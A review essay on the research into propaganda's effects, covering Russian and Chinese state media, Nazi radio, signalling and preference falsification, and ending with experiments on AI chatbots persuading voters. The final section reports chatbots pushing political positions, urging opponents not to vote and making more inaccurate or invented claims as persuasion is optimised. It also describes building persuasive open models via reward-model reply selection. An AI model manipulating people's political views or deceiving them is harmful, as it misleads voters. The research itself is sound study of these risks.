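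Shirikov tested this in three surveys in 2019 and 2020, including an online experiment with more than 22,000 Russians (*Propaganda That Sells*, The Journal of Politics). He presented the experiment as a quiz on spotting fake news and randomly varied which outlet's name and logo appeared with each story. Vladimir Putin's supporters consistently found stories more believable under a state outlet's logo than under an independent one's, even when the stories were false. In another of the surveys, most respondents agreed that the main state outlets were not independent or neutral, but most still thought these outlets reported the news accurately and completely.

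Some of the stories in the quiz criticised the government. When Shirikov attributed these to state media, Putin's supporters, who are state media's most loyal audience, no longer trusted the state outlets more than the independent ones. This suggests that a popular government has little to gain from adding honest criticism to its broadcasts, whereas in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, occasional bad news makes the good news credible. The experiment does not directly test the model, however, because the model assumes that citizens know a broadcaster's reporting habits over many stories.

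The two accounts can be combined. Larreguy and Marshall point out that when people are unsure how reliable an outlet is, they are rational to trust it more if it agrees with what they already believe. A Russian who is convinced that the country is doing well will think a channel that reports this is better informed than one that reports decline. State media can therefore end up with a loyal and misinformed audience even if no one reasons badly.

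Guriev and Treisman disagree more sharply with Shirikov about educated citizens. For Guriev and Treisman, the informed elite is the main danger to a dictator. In Shirikov's surveys, people with more education were only slightly better at telling true stories from false ones, and both supporters and critics of Putin tended to believe false stories that suited their side. Shirikov concludes that a ruler with a large and sympathetic majority can ignore sceptical citizens.

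His surveys can't show where the majority's views came from. By 2019 many respondents had spent two decades watching television that favoured Putin, so state media may have been affirming beliefs they had helped to create. Natural experiments can help to separate media's effect in creating beliefs from its effect in affirming them.

### When broadcasts changed hands

*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Maja Adena and colleagues, 2015) compared German districts with better and worse radio reception. From 1929 the democratic government broadcast political news in its own favour. The Nazi vote grew across the country, from 2.6 percent in 1928 to 18.3 percent in 1930, but it grew more slowly where people could listen to the radio. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and the same stations began to broadcast for the Nazis. At the election five weeks later, in which the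 party took 43.9 percent, access to radio helped the Nazis instead.

Nazi stormtroopers were terrorising opponents during that campaign, so the national result is weak evidence about persuasion. Comparing districts is more informative, because the terror did not depend on how well people could receive the radio. The reversal was also fast. Years of anti-Nazi broadcasts had not made enough listeners immune to the opposite message to stop the switch from working.

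In 1999, the independent channel NTV reached about three-quarters of Russia's population. The rest could watch only national channels that supported the government, so the study by Enikolopov and colleagues measures what a government gains from a monopoly on national television. Larreguy and Marshall report that Putin's Unity party lost about 9 percentage points at polling stations with a high predicted chance of receiving NTV. Enikolopov and colleagues also found that access to NTV raised the main opposition parties' combined vote by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

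A loss of 9 points is very large for a party that won about 23 percent nationally, and many times larger than the effect of Fox News on the American vote in 2000. Unity was only a few months old, so voters had no long-standing loyalty to it and knew little about it beyond what they saw on television. This fits the American finding that messages persuade most when people know little about a candidate. NTV changed how Russians voted even though it was openly partisan. The state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over the channel in 2001.

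The best evidence on how propaganda affects people with strong loyalties comes from eastern Ukraine. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) compared settlements that received Russian television from across the border with neighbouring settlements where the terrain blocked the signal. In 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea and backed separatists in the east, its channels were fiercely hostile to the new government in Kyiv. Voters who had earlier supported pro-Russian candidates were more likely to be persuaded by the broadcasts. Those who had opposed such candidates either did not respond or moved further away from Russia.

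Support for pro-Russian parties rose substantially overall because most people in the area already leaned pro-Russian. Surveys showed that attitudes changed, so Russian television did more than get its existing supporters to the polls.

A made-up example shows how the effect depends on the share of people who already sympathise with Russia. Suppose the broadcasts win a pro-Russian party the votes of 10 percent of sympathisers, who would otherwise have drifted away, and lose it the votes of 5 percent of everyone else. In a district where 70 percent are sympathisers, the party gains 7 points and loses 1.5. Where only 20 percent are, it gains 2 points and loses 4. The broadcasts would help Russia in the first district and hurt it in the second, and in both they would leave the two camps further apart. Peisakhin told the Ukrainian outlet Hromadske, in *This Is What Russian Propaganda Really Does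 To People*, that heavily biased coverage entrenches existing divisions and that directly rebutting it may be counterproductive.

Adena and colleagues found that after the Nazis had secured their rule in Germany, radio propaganda incited attacks on Jews and led ordinary citizens to denounce them to the authorities, most strongly in places with a long history of antisemitism. The broadcasts had the opposite effect where antisemitism had historically been weak. Serbian radio had a similar effect in Croatia, because listeners there had fought a war against Serbian forces only years earlier.

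### Textbooks and the uncensored internet

Schools reach people before they have formed firm political views, and hold their attention for years. Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese government introduced new politics textbooks for senior high schools, province by province. Students a year apart in the same province therefore studied different books, and provinces switched in different years. This let Davide Cantoni and colleagues separate the effect of the books from the effects of age and home region. For *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), they surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University.

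Students who had used the new books viewed China's system of government more favourably and were more sceptical of free markets, and their idea of democracy was closer to the one in the textbooks. Official documents on the reform show that the government intended to instil these views. The books had less effect on behaviour, for which the evidence was mixed. Later researchers cite the study as evidence that Chinese propaganda does little to strengthen nationalism. The students attended one of the country's most selective universities and had ample opportunity to encounter other ideas. The change of textbook still affected their answers years later, which suggests that the effect of schooling lasts much longer than that of an advertisement.

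Giving people a way around censorship may not be enough to weaken such beliefs. In a field experiment reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months and gave some of them free access to a tool for reaching blocked foreign websites. Nearly half of those students never used it, and the rest spent almost no time on foreign news. Access alone had no noticeable effect on what students knew or thought.

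Chen and Yang gave another group of students the same access and, for several months, paid them for correct answers to quizzes about news that foreign outlets had covered and Chinese media had not. These students began to read foreign news regularly and kept doing so after the payments stopped. They learned more about censored events, became more pessimistic about the Chinese economy and trusted the government less, and more of them planned to leave the country.

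Broockman and Kalla paid American Fox viewers to watch CNN. These viewers learned new things too, but most went back to Fox when the payments ended. The students in Beijing may have differed because they had ignored foreign news out of unfamiliarity rather than political loyalty. They had never learned what it contained, so they had no reason to think it worth the effort. Talgatova suggests that citizens may not look for alternatives because they do not see the government's version as false or biased.

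A government can benefit from this indifference even if its censorship is incomplete. Chen and Yang found that students passed on a little of what they had learned to their roommates. They calculated that Chinese censorship could survive even if many citizens gained access to the open internet, as long as few of them were curious about politics and news spread slowly from those who were. The experiment also shows that beliefs formed under censorship can be weak, since a few months of encouragement changed them in people who had lived under it all their lives.

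### Who is persuadable

Researchers have more recently shown Chinese propaganda to paid survey participants, which lets them test particular messages. Pan, Shao and Xu (2020), in *The Effects of Television News Propaganda*, made videos that closely resembled state television news. Viewers moved towards the policies the videos recommended, and the effect was still there up to 48 hours later. In *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, real videos about foreign violations of Chinese sovereignty, each with hundreds of thousands or millions of views, increased hostility to foreigners for up to a week. But they did not improve people's opinion of the government's performance, which is the belief an informational autocrat depends on.

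Making propaganda more entertaining does not seem to make it more effective. *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda* (Zhang and Liu, 2025) analysed seven million posts from 96 Chinese state media accounts between 2009 and 2023 and found a sharp rise in posts that present political messages as entertainment. In two large randomised experiments, this style did not increase engagement, political knowledge or attachment to the government, and it put off people who wanted serious news. The nationalist videos may have done better because they made viewers angry, whereas a light-hearted post about a ministry gives people little reason to change their minds.

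The results of these experiments differ from those of the natural experiments, and sometimes from one another, on whose minds propaganda changes. Pan and colleagues found no difference in effect between viewers with different political leanings. *Authoritarian Propaganda is Effective Across Political Contexts and Audiences*, a reanalysis of many such experiments presented in April 2026, also found that propaganda improved people's evaluations of the regime and shifted their policy views to a similar degree across a wide range of audiences. But *The consequences of political persuasion in Greater China*, a dissertation that combines randomised trials with natural experiments, found that persuasion worked better on citizens who were friendly to the regime, had family ties to state patronage or held weak opinions. It often had little effect on others, and sometimes backfired.

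The choice of topic probably explains part of the disagreement. Survey experiments typically ask about policies on which few people have settled opinions, so both supporters and critics of a regime can accept a new argument for them. Voters in Ukraine in 2014 were choosing sides in a war, and the broadcasts attacked a government that some of them had just helped bring to power. Outside an experiment, the people most hostile to a channel can also turn it off. The pooled result is good evidence that propaganda can persuade a regime's critics on particular points, but much weaker evidence that state television would win their votes.

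As in American campaigns, an experiment can miss a message's effect if participants have already heard the message. Two studies examined how Chinese state media present foreign aid. *Framing Foreign Aid* found that support for aid was already high and that reading the official arguments did not raise it further on average, probably because people had been hearing them for years. In *Authoritarian Propaganda and Domestic Support for Foreign Aid*, an experiment with 2,954 people in China, Shen found that economic and political arguments did increase support, especially among those who had seen little news about aid before.

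## How propaganda controls people who do not believe it

A citizen who does not believe state propaganda still has to decide whether to act against the government. Protest under an authoritarian government is dangerous and rarely succeeds with only a few people, so the decision depends on how strong the government seems and how many others seem likely to join. Propaganda can affect both judgements without improving the citizen's opinion of the government.

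### Propaganda as a show of strength

In *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), the political scientist Haifeng Huang proposed that governments often use propaganda to show that they are strong, with little hope of convincing anyone that they are good. A signal here is an act that a weak government could not copy. A government that puts the same stilted bulletin on every channel each evening must have obedient editors and the means to punish anyone who openly defies it.

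Suppose, using invented numbers, that any government gains 4 from being thought strong, and that a strong government loses 2 by imposing an absurd bulletin while a weak one loses 6. Imposing the bulletin would leave a strong government 2 ahead and a weak one 2 behind, so only strong governments do it. Citizens who see the bulletin can correctly conclude that their government is strong. The bulletin therefore works even if nobody believes it, whereas Kamenica and Gentzkow's broadcaster had to admit some failures to be believed.

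In a blog post on Huang's article, Xavier Márquez (2015) compares such displays with Trajan's Column in Rome, an example he takes from the historian Paul Veyne. A frieze of 184 scenes winds up the thirty-metre column, and people on the ground can't make out the scenes above the first two turns. The column's size and excess showed the emperor's greatness, whatever the carvings depicted.

Huang's first evidence came from students at a Chinese university, who had to take political education courses. Only 8 percent said they studied for these courses even somewhat actively. How much a student remembered therefore depended largely on how much they cared about their grades, and much less on what they thought of the government. Huang found that students with more exposure to the material were no more satisfied with China's system of government, but they were more likely to think the regime was strong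 and less willing to take part in dissent.

Márquez wondered whether more able students just judge the government's strength more accurately. A commenter on the post, "HF", replied that the study had compared students of similar academic standing, whose attention to the lectures varied for other reasons. This makes the result more convincing, but the study did not assign attention at random.

Huang's later experiment, in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), did randomise exposure. 598 Chinese internet users took an anonymous survey in April 2016. One group read a gushing poem by a state news editor about the sight of Xi Jinping's back. Another read an editorial attacking a property tycoon who had challenged Xi's demand that the media be loyal to the Party. A third read a report that 95 percent of overseas viewers were satisfied with a television gala that Chinese viewers had widely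 ridiculed. The control group read no propaganda.

On 0–100 scales, people who read propaganda rated the country's overall situation 4.5 points lower than the control group did and were 4.7 points more interested in moving abroad. Yet they were about 7 points less willing to join a "collective walk", a well-known code word for protest. The gala report hardly changed opinions but seemed to reduce willingness to protest by about 6 points. No subgroup that Huang examined came to like the regime better, so conversion can't explain why readers were less willing to protest.

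The experiment is weaker evidence about why people became less willing to protest. The published results cover participants' opinions of the government and willingness to protest, but not how strong they thought the state was. A threatening editorial could also have frightened people who already knew how strong the state was.

### What people think other people believe

People may also stay at home because they think propaganda has convinced everyone else. Communication scholars call this the influence of presumed influence. In 2018 researchers showed 895 Chinese internet users real state media messages, such as a polished video about China's achievements, and asked for their own views and then what they thought an average person's views were. On a 0–100 scale, the messages raised respondents' own support for the regime by 3.9 points and the support they attributed to the average person by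 9.2 points. The messages also made respondents think that others saw the regime as more stable, though they did not change how stable respondents thought it was.

This fits poorly with the simplest version of signalling theory, in which each viewer concludes that the state is strong. The messages also did not reduce respondents' own willingness to protest overall. Further analysis suggested that the messages made respondents think other people were less willing to protest, which lowered their own willingness, but that two of the messages also raised it directly and cancelled the reduction. That analysis requires stronger assumptions than the rest of the experiment, because the researchers could randomise the messages but not what people believed about others.

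False beliefs about how many people oppose a government can protect it. Suppose 70 percent of citizens oppose the government, but each of them thinks only 30 percent do. Each would protest only if at least 40 percent of the population did. They expect too few people to join, so they stay at home, and the empty streets seem to confirm that opponents are few. The government avoids a protest without winning over any opponents, whereas it would have to win over more than 30 of every 70 if they knew their true number.

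Learning the truth in private may not be enough to change this. An opponent who reads on a banned website that 70 percent share her view will still expect few people to protest if she thinks nobody else has read it. A large crowd or a leader booed on live television can change what people expect, because everyone watching knows that others are watching too. Expected turnout could then jump from 30 to 70 percent in a day, even though nobody has changed their mind about the government.

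The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for publicly expressing a preference that one does not privately hold. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, models it as a choice between two public positions. Let x measure a person's private preference, from 0 for the government's programme to 1 for the opposition's. S is the share of society, weighted by influence, that the person expects to side openly with the opposition. The person joins them if

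F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

F is the social reward for openly supporting the opposition, and f is the social reward for openly supporting the government. Each grows with the number of people expected on that side. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greater the closer a person's public position is to their private one. As S rises, F grows and f shrinks, so people with milder objections to the government also change sides. The formula leaves out any hope of changing the outcome because one ordinary person has almost no influence on it.

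People differ in how many others they need to see protesting before they join, so a few protesters can set off a chain reaction. In another invented case, a town of 100 people has 70 opponents. Five would protest alone, 10 more would join after seeing 5 people in the street, 15 more after seeing 15, and the last 40 after seeing 30. The crowd grows from 5 to 15, then 30, then 70. If the group of 10 needed to see 6 people instead of 5, the protest would end with the first five. Even the secret police could hardly detect that difference the day before.

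Kuran argues that this is why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah left Iran, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that it could succeed. In December 1978, his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April. The theory explains such surprises well, but it is hard to test in advance because opposition stays hidden until a regime is in trouble.

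### State newspapers in 59 countries

If crude propaganda displays power, rulers who can rely on repression should use more of it than rulers who need votes. In *Propaganda in Autocracies* (2023), Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter examined this using nearly eight million articles from state-run newspapers in 59 countries. They measured how positive the language around each reference to the government was, and compared it with Fox News's coverage of Republicans.

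Carter and Carter found that state newspapers were about as favourable to the regime as Fox is to Republicans in countries where elections put some real limit on the ruler. Coverage was roughly four times more positive in countries where rulers faced no such limit. Newspapers in countries with constrained rulers admitted some bad news and policy failures, which they had to do to be believed. Newspapers under unconstrained rulers told readers that the world envied their country, pretended that the opposition did not exist and, in Carter and Carter's account, routinely threatened citizens with repression.

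The pattern fits signalling theory, but elections may not cause it. Huang (2024), in a review of the book, points out that a dominant ruler can both make elections meaningless and fill the newspapers with absurd praise, while a weaker one can do neither. In Gabon in the 1990s, protests, strikes and French pressure forced President Bongo to accept term limits and independent newspapers. State media became milder in the same period, perhaps also because Bongo had become weaker.

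Carter and Carter also studied actual protests, which survey experiments cannot measure. Chinese state media issue more warnings about "stability" and "harmony" around the anniversaries of separatist movements in Tibet and Xinjiang. Few people elsewhere in China know these dates, so readers in distant provinces receive extra warnings for reasons unrelated to local events. Carter and Carter estimated that doubling these warnings in one national newspaper, the *Workers' Daily*, halved the number of protests over the following week. Huang questions how this could happen, since few people read the paper and its social media posts often receive no comments. The warnings may have reached people through other outlets, in which case the estimate is weak evidence of the newspaper's own effect.

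### Where intimidation fails

Experiments outside China show that deterrence depends heavily on the political situation. In Vietnam, *A Warning from Above* (Trinh and Truong, 2025) surveyed 950 people about propaganda against protesters. The propaganda seemed to reduce support for protest more by convincing people that the government was willing and able to punish it than by discrediting the protesters. In crisis-ridden Venezuela, *A difficult test for hard propaganda* (Lutscher and Donnay, 2025) asked people to compare propaganda images with more neutral official ones. Respondents thought the propaganda images made the government look stronger.

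*The dark logic of visual strongman propaganda* (Lutscher, Dræge and colleagues, 2026) compares the Venezuelan results with experiments in Turkey and the United States. Among opponents of the government, hard propaganda reduced stated willingness to protest by 6 to 7 percentage points in Venezuela in 2020 and in Turkey in late 2022. The Turkish participants watched a government video celebrating the nation's strength against its enemies. When the researchers repeated the experiment during the heated election campaign of spring 2023, the video still made opponents anxious and angry, but it no longer reduced their stated willingness to protest.

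One explanation, from Kuran's model, is that opponents who see many others mobilising have less reason to feel alone. But the second survey drew a different sample, and the campaign had already exposed people to a lot of similar material.

Participants may also have hidden their willingness to protest because the propaganda video made them suspicious of the survey. In 2022, half of the opponents who saw the video thought the government was behind the survey, compared with 16 percent of those who saw a nature video. But in 2023, suspicion among opponents who saw propaganda was higher, at 61 percent, and the deterrent effect had disappeared. Suspicion is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

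In the United States, hard propaganda had the opposite effect. During the Black Lives Matter protests of June 2020, Lutscher and Donnay, in *Does Hard Propaganda (Also) Work in Democracies?*, showed about a thousand Americans official pictures of Donald Trump. Trump's opponents thought a picture of him addressing security forces projected more strength than one of him at his desk, but it raised their stated willingness to protest by about 5 points on a 0–100 scale. A picture of him marching with senior officials raised it by about 8 points. Americans have a constitutional right to protest and generally less to fear from using it, so a government that looked stronger gave them little reason to stay at home.

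A sudden change of policy can undermine both soft and hard propaganda. After almost three years of strict "zero-COVID" rules, protests spread across China in November 2022, and the government dropped nearly all the restrictions in early December. Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Twisted tongue*, surveyed 3,314 people that month, using real reports from the state news agency Xinhua. Some participants read only a report in favour of reopening, either a soft one that cited medical experts or a hard one full of commands and slogans. Others read a November report defending zero-COVID before reading a reopening report in the same style. A control group read about the Moon and planets.

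People who read both soft reports rated the government's handling of the pandemic 0.16 points lower on a seven-point scale than the control group did, presumably because the expert case for reopening made the earlier expert case for lockdowns look worse. The hard report on reopening did not measurably deter people from protesting against a local lockdown. It made them rate the state 0.24 points more likely to consider such a protest rightful, since protesters could now claim to be defending Beijing's policy against local officials.

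Contradiction weakened hard propaganda less than soft propaganda. People who read the two opposing sets of slogans became 0.23 points less willing to protest. Yang and Zhu suggest that a state looks more dominant when it can reverse itself so bluntly. Unlike soft propaganda, hard propaganda can work without making sense, as long as its commands look enforceable.

### When repression weakens

Neither persuasion nor signalling can explain all of this evidence. If propaganda worked only by persuading, Huang's participants should not have become less willing to protest while their opinion of the country fell. Signalling does not easily explain the natural experiments in which broadcasts changed how people voted, because a frightened citizen can still vote against the government in a secret ballot. Most authoritarian governments probably rule over some people who believe them and others who don't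 but keep quiet, and a survey that asks openly about support may count both as supporters.

The difference between persuasion and intimidation matters most when the police become less willing or able to punish dissent. A government that has persuaded people should keep their support for a while, then lose it gradually as experience or rival media change their minds. If it has relied on intimidation, its opponents should oppose it openly as soon as they think they are safe. Crude propaganda may also have created more opponents, which is why Huang warns that it can help a regime in the short run and endanger it later. Presumed influence, the belief that propaganda has persuaded other people, could outlast the fear of the police, but a single public event can end it. Such an event can also stop a ruling party from seeming unbeatable, as happened to Hungary's Fidesz before its defeat in 2026.

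A government in serious danger may therefore gain little from more propaganda. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a regime close to collapse does best to stop paying for propaganda, while the opposition spends on its own messages. The model assumes that citizens take all messages at face value. Real citizens may also read a threat as a sign that the government is worried, or that it expects many others to protest. On 26 April 1989, the *People's Daily* warned that there would be "no peace" unless the students in Tiananmen Square dispersed. Tens of thousands of people joined them the next day, and the government ended the protests that June by sending in the army.

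## How conversation with a language model changes political opinions

A newspaper or television channel sends everyone the same message and cannot answer a person who disagrees with it. Canvassers can answer, but each talks to one voter at a time. A chatbot can hold separate conversations with many people at once and reply to each person's objections within seconds. Researchers have run large survey experiments to measure how much these conversations change political opinions and what makes one model more persuasive than another.

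### From the first rating to the last

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical experiment, run before the 2024 US presidential election. The researchers asked 2,306 Americans to rate their preference from 0 (for Kamala Harris) to 100 (for Donald Trump) and to say how likely they were to vote. Each person then wrote about a policy or personal quality that mattered to them and what they thought of the candidates on that subject.

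The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for Harris or one that argued for Trump. The bot's prompts included the person's ratings and written answers so that the bot could tailor its first reply. Its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see, instructed it to be respectful and fact-based and to begin by acknowledging the person's views. The person and the bot exchanged messages for about six minutes, and then the person answered the same rating questions again. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

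After adjustment for starting opinions, people who talked with the pro-Harris bot averaged just under 43 on the final scale, and those who talked with the pro-Trump bot averaged about 45.5. The 2.9-point gap combines the effects of both bots, which pulled in opposite directions. Other experiments compare a persuasive bot with a neutral chat or no chat, so their numbers measure the effect of one bot.

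### Three elections and a ballot measure

The bots moved opponents more than supporters. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Harris bot moved almost four points towards her, and Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Trump bot moved more than two points towards him. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the effect on Trump supporters was about four times that of the average political advertisement tested in 2016 and 2020. David Rand, the study's senior author and a Cornell professor, told Scientific American that a couple of points was "not a huge effect", though larger than one would expect from campaign videos.

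Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They also ran one on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise and regulate psychedelic drugs, in which participants answered on a scale from a firm no to a firm yes. The table gives the gap between people who talked with bots arguing for opposite sides.

| Contest | Gap between opposing bots (0–100 scale) | Gap when bots could not use facts |
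|---|---|---|
| US president: Harris and Trump | 2.9 | not tested |
| Canada: Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Poland: Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki | 9.9 | 2.2 |
| Massachusetts ballot measure, voters without extreme views | 22.7 | not tested |

The Star's *Studies* (2025) reported that bots in Canada and Poland moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points. A 10-point gap in the table combines the effects of two bots, so either one alone probably moved the average voter by less.

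The order of the results fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that campaign contact works better on ballot measures than in general elections. But the Massachusetts estimate rests on only 193 people, and the experiments differed in other ways. In the United States, the bots also had to encourage their candidate's supporters to vote and persuade opponents to stay at home. Arguing for abstention may have interfered with arguing for a candidate.

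Supporters of the bot's candidate rated their chance of voting about 2.5 points higher after the conversation. The bot told opponents that one vote would not decide the election and that abstaining can be a form of protest, but their stated chance of voting did not measurably fall.

In Rand's *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), answers about how people would vote that day suggest that talking with a chatbot changed some minds. In the United States, the share who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after talking with the pro-Harris bot than with the pro-Trump bot, and the share for Trump was 2.2 points higher after talking with the pro-Trump bot. The corresponding differences were 8.4 and 9.8 points for the Canadian candidates, and 9.5 and 6.3 points for the Polish ones. These results help answer an objection in the paper's peer-review file, where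 a referee of an early draft that covered only the American experiments wrote that small movements on a 100-point scale may not matter if they come from committed voters who move from 100 to 98. Another referee's objection, that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to its arguments than people who would never start, is harder to answer.

The American researchers contacted participants again more than a month later. About a third of the effect remained by their preferred method, which tests how closely each person's later change of opinion tracks the immediate one. In a plain comparison of the two groups, 26 percent of the original gap in candidate preference remained, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The preferred method is better at detecting small effects, but it assumes that nothing except the conversation moved a person's opinion the same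 way both times. A larger British experiment provides firmer evidence. It found that between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained after a month.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. Participants could leave after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average. GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points in conversation, compared with 6.1 points when people only read a 200-word message it had written.

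The researchers wanted to know which changes to a model would make it more persuasive. They concentrated on post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from a large body of text. One method, training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, produced no significant gain.

A second method worked better. The researchers collected another 56,283 conversations in which they knew how much each participant's opinion had changed. They used these to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how much a possible next reply will change the person's mind, given the conversation so far. At every turn of a new conversation, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent only the one the reward model scored highest. This process did not change the chatbot itself, so all the improvement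 came from discarding its weaker replies.

Selecting replies this way helps only if some are more persuasive than others. Suppose a chatbot's possible replies would change a person's opinion by 1 point on average, and their effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best of 12 replies would then change it by about 1.8 points on average. With a standard deviation of only 0.1, the best of 12 would change it by about 1.2 points. In practice the gain is smaller because the reward model sometimes picks a less persuasive reply.

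Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this explains why the method helped some models more than others. With freely available models, which had only basic training in conversation, it added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3. With commercial models it added about 0.6 points to an effect of 9.8, perhaps because their makers' training had already made their replies more alike. One of the free models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, is small enough to run on a laptop, and with the reward model it became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A small group can therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a leading company's permission or any safeguards that company puts on its own models.

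### Size, instructions and personal data

Making a model larger had a modest effect. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that appear to be the same size, released in August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points. OpenAI had changed only the post-training, by methods it has not made public. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model trained with 100 times the computing power of the largest models then available would gain slightly less than 3.5 points.

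The models' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight prompts, several of which came from psychological theories of persuasion. A prompt to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for a prompt that just said to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values, was less persuasive than the simple prompt. So was deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens without judging.

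Personal data made the least difference, although it has caused the most public concern. Fear of microtargeting, the use of data about individuals to tailor political messages to them, spread after 2016, when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica said it had used the technique in the American presidential campaign. Later experiments gave this fear limited support. In 2023, Ben Tappin and colleagues found that matching advertisements to people by a single trait could make a campaign more persuasive, but that using more traits did not increase the effect. In 2024, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found that messages GPT-4 wrote for particular kinds of reader were no more persuasive than its generic messages. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result with Americans and controversial issues.

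The much larger *Science* experiments could detect a small benefit from personalization. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. Personalization added an average of 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, and no version added more than 1 point. In Poland, Lin and colleagues told some bots not to adapt to the person at all. The gap between the opposing bots was 1.6 points smaller than usual, a difference that chance could easily explain.

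Microtargeting adds little if the same arguments work on most people. In a hypothetical audience, an argument about cost moves half the people by 6 points and the other half by 4, while an argument about fairness does the reverse. Sending everyone the same argument gains 5 points on average, and sending each half the argument that moves it more gains 6. If the cost argument instead moved everyone by 6 points and the fairness argument moved everyone by 4, targeting would gain nothing over sending everyone the cost argument. The small measured benefit of microtargeting suggests that real audiences are closer to the second case.

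### More claims, more errors

Hackenburg and colleagues think a model's persuasiveness depended mainly on how many factual claims it made. They used GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers to count the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise. The number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions they tested.

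The Canadian and Polish experiments also support the importance of facts. When Lin and colleagues barred the bots from using facts, the gap in effect between opposing bots shrank by more than half in Canada and by more than three-quarters in Poland. But the prompt in those conditions also prohibited rational argument and counterevidence, so the bots relied on metaphors. One told a voter that Carney would steer the economy like a captain in rough seas. The experiments show that bots persuade poorly without reasons, but they can't separate the effect of facts from the effect of rational argument in general.

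Models became less accurate as they made more claims. In the *Science* experiments, 81 percent of all claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. The information prompt cut the share for the newer GPT-4o from 78 to 62 percent. The reward model, trained only to predict changes in opinion, lowered the accuracy of the free models by about 2 percentage points. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one and about 13 percentage points less accurate. According to the news site AIhub, Rand suspects that a model pushed to make more and more claims eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing claims.

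The errors themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one large Llama model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Removing the false claims could still make a campaign's bot less persuasive, because it would have fewer claims to make.

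Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personal data would move the average person by 15.9 points and people who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. It would make more than 22 claims in a conversation, and 30 percent of them would be inaccurate.

Accuracy also depended on which side a bot took. In the American election experiment, messages from the pro-Trump bot scored 22.5 points lower for accuracy, on a 0–100 scale, than messages from the pro-Harris bot. Bots that argued for the right-wing candidate were also less accurate in Canada and Poland, but only by about 2 points in Canada and 6 in Poland when they could use facts. On psychedelics, the two sides were about equally accurate. Lin and colleagues had another AI system, from Perplexity, rate the messages, and a politically balanced group of 801 Americans broadly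 agreed with a sample of its ratings.

Some of those ratings concern judgements more than facts. The Perplexity system gave zero both to a message praising Trump's integrity and to one praising Harris's transparency. A referee asked whether a claim that Trump had handled the pandemic well could be fact-checked at all. The exact size of the American gap is therefore uncertain, although the researchers found a gap in the same direction when 12 other models wrote opening replies. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, political communication researchers quoted in Nature Asia, think AI persuasion can exploit "imbalances in what the models 'know'". On that view, models have learned from text that contains fewer accurate arguments for one side, and instructing them to be truthful does not correct this.

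### AI against expert persuaders

None of these experiments shows whether a skilled person could do as well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They had humans and leading AI models compete to change the minds of British participants on ten policy questions. The written conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The researchers compared each persuader's effect with that of a non-political chat with GPT-4o.

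The researchers recruited several kinds of opponent for the AI. The weakest were ordinary people from an online panel. To find more talented amateurs, they held a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the ten questions themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research. The last group was professional canvassers from a fundraising company, who had typically held around 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The best performers could win prizes of up to £1,000.

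| Human persuaders | Their effect (points, 0–100 scale) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
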